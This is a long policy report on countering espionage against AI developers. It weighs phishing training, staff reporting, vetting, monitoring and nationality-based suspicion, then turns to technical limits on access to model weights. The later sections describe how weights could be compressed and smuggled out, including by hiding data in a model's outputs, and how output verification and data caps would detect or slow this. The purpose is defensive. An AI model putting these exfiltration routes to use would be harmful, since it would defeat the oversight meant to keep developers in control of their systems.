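The best evidence on training comes from a hospital system. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health for eight months and sent them ten different fake phishing emails. The hospital system randomly assigned staff to five groups. Four groups each saw a different kind of training page if they clicked the link, and the fifth saw only an error message.

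At one hospital, trained staff clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The email itself mattered far more. The least convincing fooled 1 or 2 per cent of recipients, and the most convincing fooled about 30 per cent. How recently someone had taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference.

Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test. They may already have been more careful, but staff who finished a plain page of advice showed no such gain, which suggests that the exercise taught them something. In any one test, most employees don't click and so receive no training.

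Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Some watched lectures, some also did exercises, and a control group of 462 had no training before the test. Each person then received one fake email. Neither kind of training significantly changed how many people clicked on the email or reported it. The difficulty of the email again mattered more, with 7 per cent clicking on the easy ones and 15 per cent on the hard ones.

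The title of that study overstates its evidence. If about one in ten untrained people click, chance alone can shift the click rate in a group of 462 by nearly three percentage points in either direction. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of 1.7 points, so its result is compatible with the hospital's result.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a trial with about 4,500 employees, helps explain why the benefit is so small. Training reduced clicks slightly, but no more than an email that only warned people about the consequences of failing another test, so the benefit apparently came from the reminder that phishing exists. Some training may even do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, 801 people in the group with a voluntary training page clicked on two or more dangerous emails, compared with 647 in the group without one.

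Companies that sell training report much better results. According to ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working*, KnowBe4 found that about a third of employees were likely to fall for a phishing email before training and 19 per cent after three months. It claims cuts of up to 80 per cent in the longer run. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effects of easier test emails or careless staff leaving. The hospital's annual course, which made no detectable difference, used KnowBe4's material.

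The trials' results are consistent with the wider research. In a 2024 analysis of 69 studies, quoted by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, researchers at Leiden University found that training clearly improves knowledge and attitudes but changes behaviour only minimally.

None of these trials took place at an AI developer, whose staff probably know more about computers than hospital staff do. The trials also tested mass emails, whereas a spy can write to one person.

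### Messages that AI writes for one person

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, a 2024 experiment, compared four kinds of email on 101 people. When an AI system researched the recipients and wrote the emails without human help, 54 per cent clicked on the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts. The rate was 56 per cent for AI emails with some human editing and 12 per cent for ordinary phishing emails, which served as a control.

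Each group had only about 25 people, so either AI or the experts could be well ahead despite the tie. The gap between 54 and 12 per cent is too large to be chance. It shows how effective tailoring is, and AI now makes tailoring cheap enough to use on everybody.

Limiting what staff publish should make messages that target them less convincing, but perhaps not by much. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written messages with four levels of personal detail. People rated the messages 60 out of 100 on average for how convincing they were, and the most personalised scored only 7.6 points higher than the least. In 37 per cent of the responses, people said they would open the link. These were survey answers, and people may behave differently when dealing with a full inbox.

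*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) similarly reports that readers found AI-written emails drawn from public social media data more realistic and less suspicious than known phishing emails. The more personal an email seemed, the less they suspected it. The two groups of readers had similar knowledge of phishing, so the difference probably came from the emails. But an attacker who knows almost nothing about someone can still write a plausible message, as the hackers did when they posed as puzzled ChatGPT users.

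### Teaching people to spot a false recruiter

Britain's best-known campaign against false recruiters is Think Before You Link. The government's protective security agency, then called CPNI and now NPSA, launched it across the civil service in April 2021. NPSA's *Think before you link*, a briefing pack for managers, summarises the advice in four steps: recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to the security manager and remove the person from one's network.

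CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021), an account of the campaign's launch, reports that the campaign reached more than 450,000 civil servants and that visits to its website rose by 3,630 per cent in a month. These figures don't measure whether anyone refused a spy's approach. The briefing pack suggests a better test, in which employers compare their reporting statistics from before and after the campaign.

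In a 2022 survey of 1,000 professionals, which the University of Portsmouth published when the campaign's app came out, 53 per cent could not name a state that posts fake profiles. *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK* (Button, Shepherd and Jung, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 professionals who use social media for work. About a quarter either didn't check connection requests or accepted them despite warning signs.

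The university's press release, *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* (2025), concludes from that one-quarter share that leaving people to police themselves "isn't working well". The survey can't establish this, because the share might have been a third or a half without any campaigns. It does show that many people remain easy to approach after years of advice.

Button and colleagues also found that people who prefer contacts like themselves tend to reject profiles with signs of espionage, while people who welcome difference are more likely to accept them. AI researchers may be open to strangers because their field rewards it. A spy posing as a fellow researcher would also get past those who prefer contacts like themselves.

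The warning signs are also going out of date quickly. The Government of Canada's guidance tells people to look out for spelling mistakes, a generic job description, a photograph of someone who looks too young for the job title, broken links on the company's website and payment in cryptocurrency. AI can correct the spelling and build the website. The advice to ask for more information about an employer will stay useful for longer. So will suspicion of anyone who offers more money for non-public information, because a spy has to ask for that information.

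Slogans have a poor record. Schneier on Security's *Why Take9 Won't Improve Cybersecurity* criticises a campaign that asks people to pause for nine seconds before they click, and notes that the American government tried something similar about a decade ago with "Stop. Think. Connect." Think Before You Link is more specific and tells people to report as well as to think.

### Why one report can be worth more than ten refusals

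A spy can get in if just one recipient falls for a message, but a single report can warn the company. Suppose a spy writes to ten employees, each with a 10 per cent chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 65 per cent. Training that lowers the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, as at the hospital, reduces this to 58 per cent. Reducing it to 10 per cent would require a click rate of about 1 per cent.

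Now suppose each of the ten has a 5.6 per cent chance of reporting the message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found that average rate among 19,341 employees of an American university who received up to 17 fake phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. The company then has a 44 per cent chance of hearing from at least one of them. If the reporting rate rises to 20 per cent, the chance is 89 per cent.

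The evidence that people can learn to report fake emails is better than the evidence that they can learn never to click on them, though it is far from conclusive. At the university, 43 per cent of those who reported one fake email also reported the next, compared with 4 per cent of those who hadn't. Some people are more inclined to report than others, so the gap doesn't show that anyone can learn the habit. Hydari and colleagues also found that people who had clicked once were more likely to click again, but that this tendency largely disappeared when the training page urged them to report. That comparison covers only 17 emails and their training pages, so something else about the pages may explain the difference.

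*Phishing in Organizations* tested whether employees could serve as an alarm system. It found that their reports quickly revealed new phishing campaigns and that they kept reporting over a long period. Rozema and Davis grouped employees by the email and the training they had received. In 36 to 55 per cent of the groups, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked, while in the rest the warning came too late or not at all.

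A report of a suspicious message is useful only if someone is on duty to read it at once, delete the message from other inboxes and warn the other recipients, because intruders can take over a company's cloud systems within hours. False alarms add to the work. If 4,000 employees each reported one message a month, the security team would have about 190 to sort every working day, though software could sort most of them.

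Staff reports matter most for approaches made through personal email, LinkedIn, phone calls or conferences. The company's filters don't cover these channels, and only the person approached can reveal the approach. A report button in the company's mail program doesn't help in these cases, so staff also need someone they can call or message about a vague worry.

*Phishing Your Staff*, from the British security research centre CREST, warns that fear of punishment can stop employees from reporting incidents and make them resentful. In a laboratory experiment, the centre's researchers tested penalties, such as loss of pay, and compulsory courses for people who clicked on phishing emails. Both harmed people's wellbeing, so CREST recommends brief training instead.

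In the 2024 trial, a warning about consequences reduced clicks as much as training did, but it may discourage someone who has already clicked from reporting the click. A company can recover much more easily from a click reported within minutes than from one never reported, so it should accept a few more clicks in exchange for more reports. Rewards are not an easy alternative, because they changed neither detection nor reporting in that trial.

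Employees taken in by false recruiters have even more reason to fear blame, because they have job hunting and perhaps payments to hide. They will report little through a channel that leads to their own manager. The security team could promise to keep job hunting confidential and to treat a first report of a paid assignment as help. The Canadian guidance also lists the domestic intelligence service's phone number, so people can report without telling their employer.

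### What is worth the trouble

Reviewing papers and talks before release delays rivals in learning a method they haven't found, and giving staff the same job title slows a spy who is looking for people with access. Neither measure will stop a state that is prepared to wait. Review should be limited to few papers and talks, because every paper it delays also slows science.

Annual courses, slogans and general requests to be vague online mainly provide reassurance. Managers can count completed courses or edited profiles, but a spy's chances of success barely change. Regulators and insurers often expect an annual course, so many companies can't abolish it, but they can shorten it.

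A few measures are worth taking because they require so little. A company can leave the names of security products out of its advertisements and the names of storage engineers out of its papers. It can pay to have data brokers remove the personal details of the staff whose access matters most. It can also give those staff a short talk about false recruiters, with real examples and the name of the person to report them to.

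The reporting channel costs more because people have to answer it day and night. The money may already be in the budget. One hour of annual training for 4,000 employees takes about two working years of staff time, the equivalent of employing two people for a year to read the reports.

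## Do vetting and monitoring of staff work, and what do they cost?

Vetting means checking people before hiring them, and monitoring means tracking what they do afterwards. Both catch impostors and thieves who make mistakes. But spies are so rare among employees that even a good test flags far more honest people than spies. The harm these measures do therefore depends mostly on how a company treats the people it flags.

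### What the companies now do

OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separated parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to a Financial Times report of 24 November 2026 that Constantin summarises. OpenAI also keeps public and private meeting rooms in different areas with different access rules. Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, in which they monitor its staff. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

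The newspaper relied on people familiar with the companies' plans. The companies' public statements are vaguer. Anthropic said it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and OpenAI said it takes the protection of its technology and people seriously. OpenAI's sweeps for listening devices became widely known only when one found a recorder.

Counterintelligence hiring has grown quickly. According to Revelio Labs data cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic had hired 33 people for such work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia had hired 16. The totals don't show how many of these people watch colleagues and how many study foreign hackers.

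Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. If all 33 of Anthropic's recruits earned $500,000 each, they would cost $16.5 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of what the company pays SpaceX for computing. Experienced people are harder to find than the money to pay them, and a former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand exceeds supply.

The jobs have also become more senior. In early 2024 OpenAI sought an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. It now wants one with at least eight years' experience and an American security clearance, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the companies' job advertisements. The government has already investigated anyone who holds a clearance.

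### What each check catches and misses

Identity checks are meant to confirm that applicants are who they say they are. American employers must inspect every new employee's documents, and many also compare them with government records. A North Korean worker using a living American's name can pass that comparison because the record is genuine. Impostors have a much harder time when employers meet candidates in person and compare their faces with their documents. AI developers whose staff work in San Francisco can do this at almost no cost, but it would not have stopped Linwei Ding at Google, who worked under his own name.

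Background vetting checks whether a person's past suggests a risk. It covers earlier jobs, qualifications and criminal records, and for sensitive posts may include debts and business interests abroad. It can find only problems that already exist. A study of about 120 insider cases, published by Britain's CPNI in 2013, found that in 76 per cent the insiders decided on their own to abuse their access after they had joined. Only 6 per cent had joined to do harm.

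Even perfect vetting at hiring would therefore have stopped few of those insiders. But the study could include only people who had been caught, and a trained state agent is probably better at avoiding detection than a disgruntled employee.

Governments examine people more intrusively than private employers can, and they still miss spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, passed two lie-detector tests during those years.

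Continuing evaluation repeats the checks after hiring. American agencies used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years, and now use automated checks that continuously look for new arrests, debts and similar events. A company could do something similar on a small scale by requiring staff with sensitive access to declare outside work, then comparing their answers with public company records. Ding would probably have lied about his start-up, but a search for his name might have revealed it sooner.

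Huxiu describes three kinds of software used to monitor insider risk. One collects the company's security logs in one place, another monitors for sensitive data leaving the company, and a third looks for people whose behaviour suddenly changes. Ding's uploads got past the second kind. The third compares people's behaviour with their own past behaviour, so it may miss someone who steals a little every week from the start.

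Logs have been more useful to investigators for reconstructing a case than for starting one. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI, allegedly asked an internal AI tool which company officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne. The tool evidently logged the question, but OpenAI found the recorder through a routine sweep.

A sweep for listening devices combines a hand search with instruments. Radio receivers find bugs that transmit, but not recorders that only store sound. To find recorders, technicians use a detector that responds to electronic components even when the power is off, though a conference room full of screens and cables sets it off constantly.

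The frequency of sweeps matters as much as the equipment used. A device planted at a random moment stays in place for half the interval between sweeps on average, which is about three days with weekly sweeps and six weeks with quarterly ones. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer (IANS, *US AI firms face growing spy threat*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. If the files came from company meetings, the sweep stopped the recording only after information had been lost.

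These checks also tend to stop below the top of a company. Huxiu reports that security teams have no veto over executives and that about 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk of spies reaching them. At Nvidia, for example, Jensen Huang lost his post as chief executive, according to Ma, after admitting an affair with the Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying. Huang says he does not believe she was a spy, China denies the allegation, and Nvidia's board does not think she obtained company secrets.

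Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that colleagues need a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. An executive who is already emotionally involved may dismiss a warning. Few security officers can overrule their boss, but the board is better placed to do so.

### Five spies among 5,000 staff

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff and five of them are spies. It runs a test that catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. The test flags four spies and about 100 innocent people, so only one alert in 26 is correct, and it misses the fifth spy.

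Real tests can do much worse. In 2003 the US National Research Council applied the same reasoning to lie detectors, using a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. A test lenient enough to fail only about 40 innocent people would catch two spies. According to Huxiu, some security chiefs recommend lie detectors for AI companies, but US federal law has barred most private employers from using them to screen staff since 1988.

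Monitoring software tests staff continuously. If it wrongly flagged a random 2 per cent of honest staff every month, it would flag about 21 per cent of them at least once a year, or more than 1,000 people. In practice it would wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as researchers who work at night, travel often and download large files.

Defenders of monitoring reply that an alert is only a reason to look more closely. Spending ten hours on each of the 104 alerts would take one investigator about seven months, which is little work for finding four spies. A second, independent test of the same accuracy would leave about three spies and two innocent people flagged. This reply is right as long as the company acts only after the closer look. If it quietly denies promotion to everyone it flags, it harms 100 honest people to stop four spies.

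The second test helps much less if a trip to China triggers both, because an engineer who visits her parents then fails twice.

Published figures from American defence contractors give a rough idea of what share of reports reflect real incidents. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' security, received more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal 2025, according to IANS. It identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreigners were seeking sensitive information or technology. That is about one incident for every eight reports, up from one for every twelve a year earlier, although several reports may concern the same incident. The reports were about strangers, so nobody lost a career over a false alarm.

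One such report came from an AI engineer at Google, who told the New York Times that a woman had approached him at a gym, claimed to come from near his home town and later suggested lunch near his hotel. Google later told him she was most likely a spy.

### Suspicion by nationality

A company could reduce false alerts by testing only some of its staff. The table compares the same test on three groups, using invented figures for how many of the five spies are in each.

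| Who takes the test | People | Spies among them | Spies caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5,000 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Staff from one country | 1,000 | 4 | 3.2 | 20 | 14% |
| Staff who can reach the weights | 200 | 3 | 2.4 | 4 | 38% |

Selecting staff by country is less efficient than it looks, because 996 of the 1,000 people it singles out are innocent and a foreign service can avoid the test by recruiting someone else. Selecting by access works better as long as spies seek out people who can reach the secret, as a state recruiting deliberately would. It also treats colleagues in the same job alike.

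The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, shows the harm that suspicion based on nationality can do. It was meant to counter Chinese economic espionage, but it also pursued academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or posts. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in 77 cases, almost 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers the theft of trade secrets as well as spying for a state.

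The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants were in China and out of reach, but other cases failed. Prosecutors dropped charges against an MIT engineering professor a year after arresting him, and a judge acquitted a professor at the University of Tennessee. When the department closed the programme, its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said it had contributed to a harmful perception that prosecutors treated people with ties to China differently, but that genuine security concerns had driven the cases.

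In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers and about six in ten had considered leaving the country. An association of Asian American scholars ran the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Even if the true figures were half as high, the effect on AI companies would be serious. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States.

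The same suspicion has returned with the recent cases. Two days after the Justice Department announced Alfozan's arrest, HotAir, a conservative American site, ran *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). We can't answer that question from one man's case, and nobody has charged him with working for a foreign government. At a June 2026 hearing of the House committee on China, some witnesses cautioned against broad anti-China measures, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026).

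Foreign intelligence services often approach their own citizens first, because they share a language and can threaten relatives at home. This is a serious argument for scrutinizing some nationalities more closely. But it also makes an employee with family in Shanghai a likely victim of pressure, and victims are more likely to report pressure to an employer that offers help than to one that already suspects them. A company can ask everyone with sensitive access whether anyone has pressured them or their family. American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, except for jobs that require a security clearance.

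Other precautions also treat staff differently based on personal characteristics. IANS reports that some companies have discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad, for fear that spies will seduce them. Such a rule would hold back those men's careers and would not protect married executives.

### Privacy and the people who raise alarms

Monitoring work laptops also captures private messages, since people use the same machine to write to doctors, lawyers and partners. A company can limit the intrusion by recording which files people move, and reading what they write only when an investigator gives a reason that somebody else approves. The investigators need monitoring too, because anyone who can search every employee's messages would be a valuable recruit for a foreign intelligence service.

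Monitoring tools can also expose people who report wrongdoing, because an employee copying documents for a regulator looks much like a thief in the logs. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI staff had been warning the company's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and that some took their concerns to the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. The public knows of these warnings only because five people talked to a reporter, and an insider-risk team would try to detect that kind of contact.

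It can be hard to tell whether a company is punishing a leak or retaliating against an employee for raising concerns. OpenAI dismissed researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. He has said that a major reason was a memo he shared with board members, warning that foreign spies could steal the company's secrets. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissal may have discouraged other employees from raising similar worries.

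Defenders of the companies answer that a spy can pose as a whistleblower, and that nobody can tell the two apart without investigating. That justifies examining the copied files, but not tracing an employee's calls to a regulator. Federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or lawyer to report a suspected violation. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules help only if the monitoring team is told not to look for the people who use them.

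### What only a government can supply

Companies can check documents and logs, but they can't see a foreign intelligence service's plans. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place insider-threat programmes at level 3 of their scale for protecting insights, a level they think companies can reach while keeping a recognisable corporate structure. They put government-standard vetting at levels 4 and 5, and warn that companies may need government help with some measures at those levels. They advise companies that may one day need such protection to start planning personnel security now, because it takes years to build.

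Threat briefings are the least intrusive kind of help because nobody has to investigate any employee. An agency that knows a foreign service is approaching AI researchers through a certain conference can warn the companies. If the warning draws on secret sources, someone at the company needs a clearance to hear it. Only the government grants clearances, and it seldom gives them to non-citizens. A company could get its security chief cleared easily enough, but requiring a clearance for everyone near the weights would exclude many of its researchers.

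Checks against intelligence records would help most with applicants sent by a state. A company could submit an applicant's name, with consent, and an agency could look for known links to a foreign service. The agency would have to decide whether two records concern the same person, which the House Intelligence Committee calls identity resolution. This is difficult because many people share a name, and transliteration from Chinese or Arabic makes it harder. An agency may also be unable to explain a match without revealing its source, so an innocent applicant could lose a job and never learn why.

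Letting people appeal to an official who can see the record would reduce that danger. Limiting such checks to the few posts with control over the model weights would also reduce it, because checking more names produces more false matches.

In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith recommends that the government give companies classified intelligence, help them with vetting and investigations, and respond quickly to incidents. In return, the companies would meet serious standards for privileged access, monitoring and outside suppliers. For smaller firms whose technology suddenly becomes important, Feith proposes voluntary security assessments and a named official to call, with stronger duties for those that later receive classified information. He also says that measures against insiders must protect civil liberties and openness.

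### Congress and the agencies since July 2026

Former officials made a similar case to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said Chinese intelligence would now be looking at frontier AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said counterterrorism work after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese attempts to place people in American firms. Defense One notes that the White House has ordered agencies to help safeguard advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

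Rick Crawford, the committee's chairman, said the United States must not copy the surveillance systems of authoritarian states and that closer links between intelligence and law enforcement need rigorous oversight (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). His warning was about government surveillance and doesn't limit how companies monitor their own staff.

Federal support was already mixed. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directed agencies to work with willing AI companies to protect their technology, including by helping them vet staff. Before the committee's hearing on 15 July about the states' own efforts, the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53 per cent rise in counterintelligence arrests, according to Legis1 (2026). Yet by October the bureau had made deep cuts to its counterintelligence squads as it concentrated on violent crime and immigration, according to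 KCLU's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (2026). Arrests usually follow long investigations, so fewer investigators now may mean fewer arrests in later years.

The administration has also disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, six people told the New York Times, according to IANS. The strike force, a joint effort by the Justice and Commerce Departments, had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. In response, a White House official said the administration had taken enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions to protect American technology. These may include the Super Intelligence Task Force, which the Justice Department announced on 5 November to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and criminals.

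Most of the newer measures concern computers more than people. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that members of both parties proposed a bill in October to produce federal guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defence. In a November report mostly about Chinese AI models in the American economy, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends sharing more information about threats.

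On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a campaign against AI-assisted hacking that involves all 55 of its field offices, according to *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026). It aims partly to reach victims faster, since many call the bureau only after an attack. An AI company that suspects an employee also needs an official it already knows, but Countershift focuses on hacking and ends on 1 March.

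## Which limits on access protect the weights once someone has been compromised?

Some attempts to compromise staff will succeed however carefully a company chooses and trains them. Limits on access then determine what the spy can do. A spy who controls an engineer's laptop still has to log in to other systems, reach a machine that holds the weights, read them in usable form and send terabytes out unnoticed, and different measures block each step.

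### Logins that a spy can't phish

An employee who types a password into a fake login page gives it to the attacker. The attacker can also use a six-digit code from the employee's phone if they enter it within a minute or so. A hardware security key, a small device that proves the employee's identity by signing a message from the website, prevents this. The signature includes the address of the site the employee is visiting, so one made on a fake page doesn't work on the real one, even if the employee is completely fooled.

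The evidence for security keys is better than for any other measure here. In a 2019 study of attacks on its users' accounts, Google found that codes sent by text message stopped 76 per cent of targeted attacks and security keys stopped all. In 2022 a phishing campaign reached staff at two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Three Cloudflare employees typed their passwords into the fake page, but the hackers could not log in because Cloudflare required security keys. At Twilio the hackers logged in and reached customer data. At $50 each, two keys for each of 4,000 employees would cost about $400,000.

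Hardware keys don't help once an attacker is on the device, because malware can use a session the employee has already opened. They may not help against flaws in the login system either, and Hacktron researchers used such flaws to take over OpenAI accounts. RAND puts hardware keys at SL2 and asks staff to use the key again for sensitive actions after as little as 60 seconds. After that time, malware has to wait until the employee next touches the key before it can take a sensitive action.

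### Fewer people, and never one alone

At SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own programs on the weights, through a connection that limits how much data comes back. At most 50 should work with the weights freely, in a room with no outside connection, and at most 20 should be able to copy them. Everyone else would use an interface that lets them question the model, or adjust its training, without reading the weights.

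The design of the interface to the weights matters as much as the number of people with access. RAND points out that a program that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but someone can run it repeatedly to copy the whole model.

Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Much of the burden of cutting access falls on researchers who study how models work internally, because their usual software gives them all the weights.

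RAND's suggested allowance of one gigabyte of results a month could also be tight. If a model produces 10,000 two-byte numbers at one stage of its calculation for every token (a word or part of a word), a researcher collecting these numbers would use up the allowance after about 50,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

If access to the weights requires approval by two people, one compromised account is not enough to reach them. If 2 per cent of accounts are compromised and a spy can't choose who approves a request, the chance that both accounts are compromised is one in 2,500 instead of one in 50. The second person may approve out of habit, though. Prosecutors say a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him at Google, and a colleague who would do that might also approve a request without checking it.

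A spy who controls two laptops could use one to propose a change to the code that guards the weights and the other to approve it while everyone is asleep. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours so that other people can see the change and block it. No published study measures how many thefts such rules have prevented. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, but only after Edward Snowden, who had worked as one, had copied a huge number of its files.

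Compartmentalisation limits how far an intruder can move from the first foothold. The TanStack attackers could search only the OpenAI repositories that two employees could open, and those repositories contained few credentials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the main principle for protecting insights and make it stricter at every level from 2 to 5. Compartmentalising insights burdens researchers more than compartmentalising weights, because the restrictions have to cover everyday conversations and documents.

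Access to the plans for defending the weights also needs to be limited. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety and security goals, omits details that would reveal too much to attackers about its current protections. But Anthropic shares the full version with every full-time employee, so a spy who took over any one of their accounts might be able to read it. At SL4, RAND would treat important details of the security system as secrets themselves.

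### Weights that stay encrypted in use

Companies commonly encrypt stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone with administrator access to the machine, including an intruder, could then copy them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the decryption key inside a protected part of the chip. The chip decrypts the weights only there, and only for approved programs that return only the model's answers.

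This would also reduce a company's dependence on its cloud providers' staff, who were at the centre of the dispute between Habryka and Anthropic. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, although they thought in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for everyday use. It may slow models only slightly. Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing, measured a slowdown below 7 per cent for typical language-model queries on one of Nvidia's chips.

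Confidential computing offers weaker protection against someone with physical access to the machine. RAND noted that the versions then available for AI chips did not cover physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Confidential computing therefore works best in a guarded building. It also does not stop an approved program from leaking the weights.

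### Why size protects weights but not insights

A thief who has read the weights still has to get them out. A company can cap how much data leaves the systems that hold them, and the cap works whichever account or software flaw the thief used. The table shows how long it would take to copy out different secrets under two caps. The first is the one-megabit connection from the earlier example, and the second is 400 kilobytes an hour, which RAND gives as an example allowance for researchers who run their own programs on the weights.

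| What the thief is copying | Size | At one megabit per second | At 400 kilobytes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights of a large model | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 570 years |
| The same weights, shrunk to a sixteenth | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 36 years |
| A large collection of source code | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours | Nearly 3 years |
| A document describing a training recipe | 100 kilobytes | Under a second | 15 minutes |
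| An idea a researcher can explain over dinner | None | No transfer needed | No transfer needed |

The recipe is 20 million times smaller than the weights, so any cap on outbound data that lets people work would also let the recipe out. A cap also can't stop people from sharing it in conversation.

The second row accounts for a thief compressing the weights before copying them out. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model about 16-fold, then repaired it with extra training on roughly 0.01 per cent of the original training text. It scored 54.9 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 per cent before compression. The repair would be impractical for an ordinary user of a model, but a thief could accept it.

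A larger model lost more, falling from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent under milder compression, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They think 100-fold compression may be possible for big models, based on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, but they did not fully test a large model after compressing it. RAND had already advised companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file.

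A cap delays a thief, which helps only if somebody is looking for them. Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a thief would take to hide the weights of a model the size of GPT-4 in text sent to 200,000 fake customer accounts. Their figures imply about 6,000 days for the full weights and 188 days after 32-fold compression. If the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. If the daily chance is 2 per cent, the thief succeeds only about 2 per cent of the time even with compression.

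### Customers need answers, so some data must leave

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. The two sides may have had different systems in mind. Researchers can often work within a cap, but a popular chatbot sends out far too much text to do so.

At SL4, RAND suggests capping the data that leaves a system each year at about 5 per cent of the weights' size, or 100 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about three terabytes a day in total. A single system serving them all would reach its yearly cap in under an hour. A company could divide the work among thousands of systems, each with its own cap, but a thief who broke into all of them could take a small piece of the weights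 from each.

Compressing the answers would allow a tighter cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a model shortened its answers and software then compressed them, together reducing them to about 3 per cent of their original size.

The same researchers tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected system asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to improve its own answer. On school mathematics problems that only stronger models had solved, the small model got 23 per cent right. It got 19 per cent right when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from revising its answer, not from the large model's replies. Shorter answers look like the more practical option for now.

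Developers can also check whether a model's answers carry hidden data. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a random number then selects one. A thief who controls the server can change some of those selections so that the words encode the weights while the text still reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a second, trusted server repeat the calculation with the same random numbers and compare the words.

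Even uncompromised servers produce slightly different outputs, because chips round numbers differently, and a thief can hide data in those differences. The researchers still estimate that checking the outputs would cut the hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. If a terabyte of text leaves each day, copying a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, a similar length of time, so much of the stolen model's advantage would be gone by the time the copy was complete.

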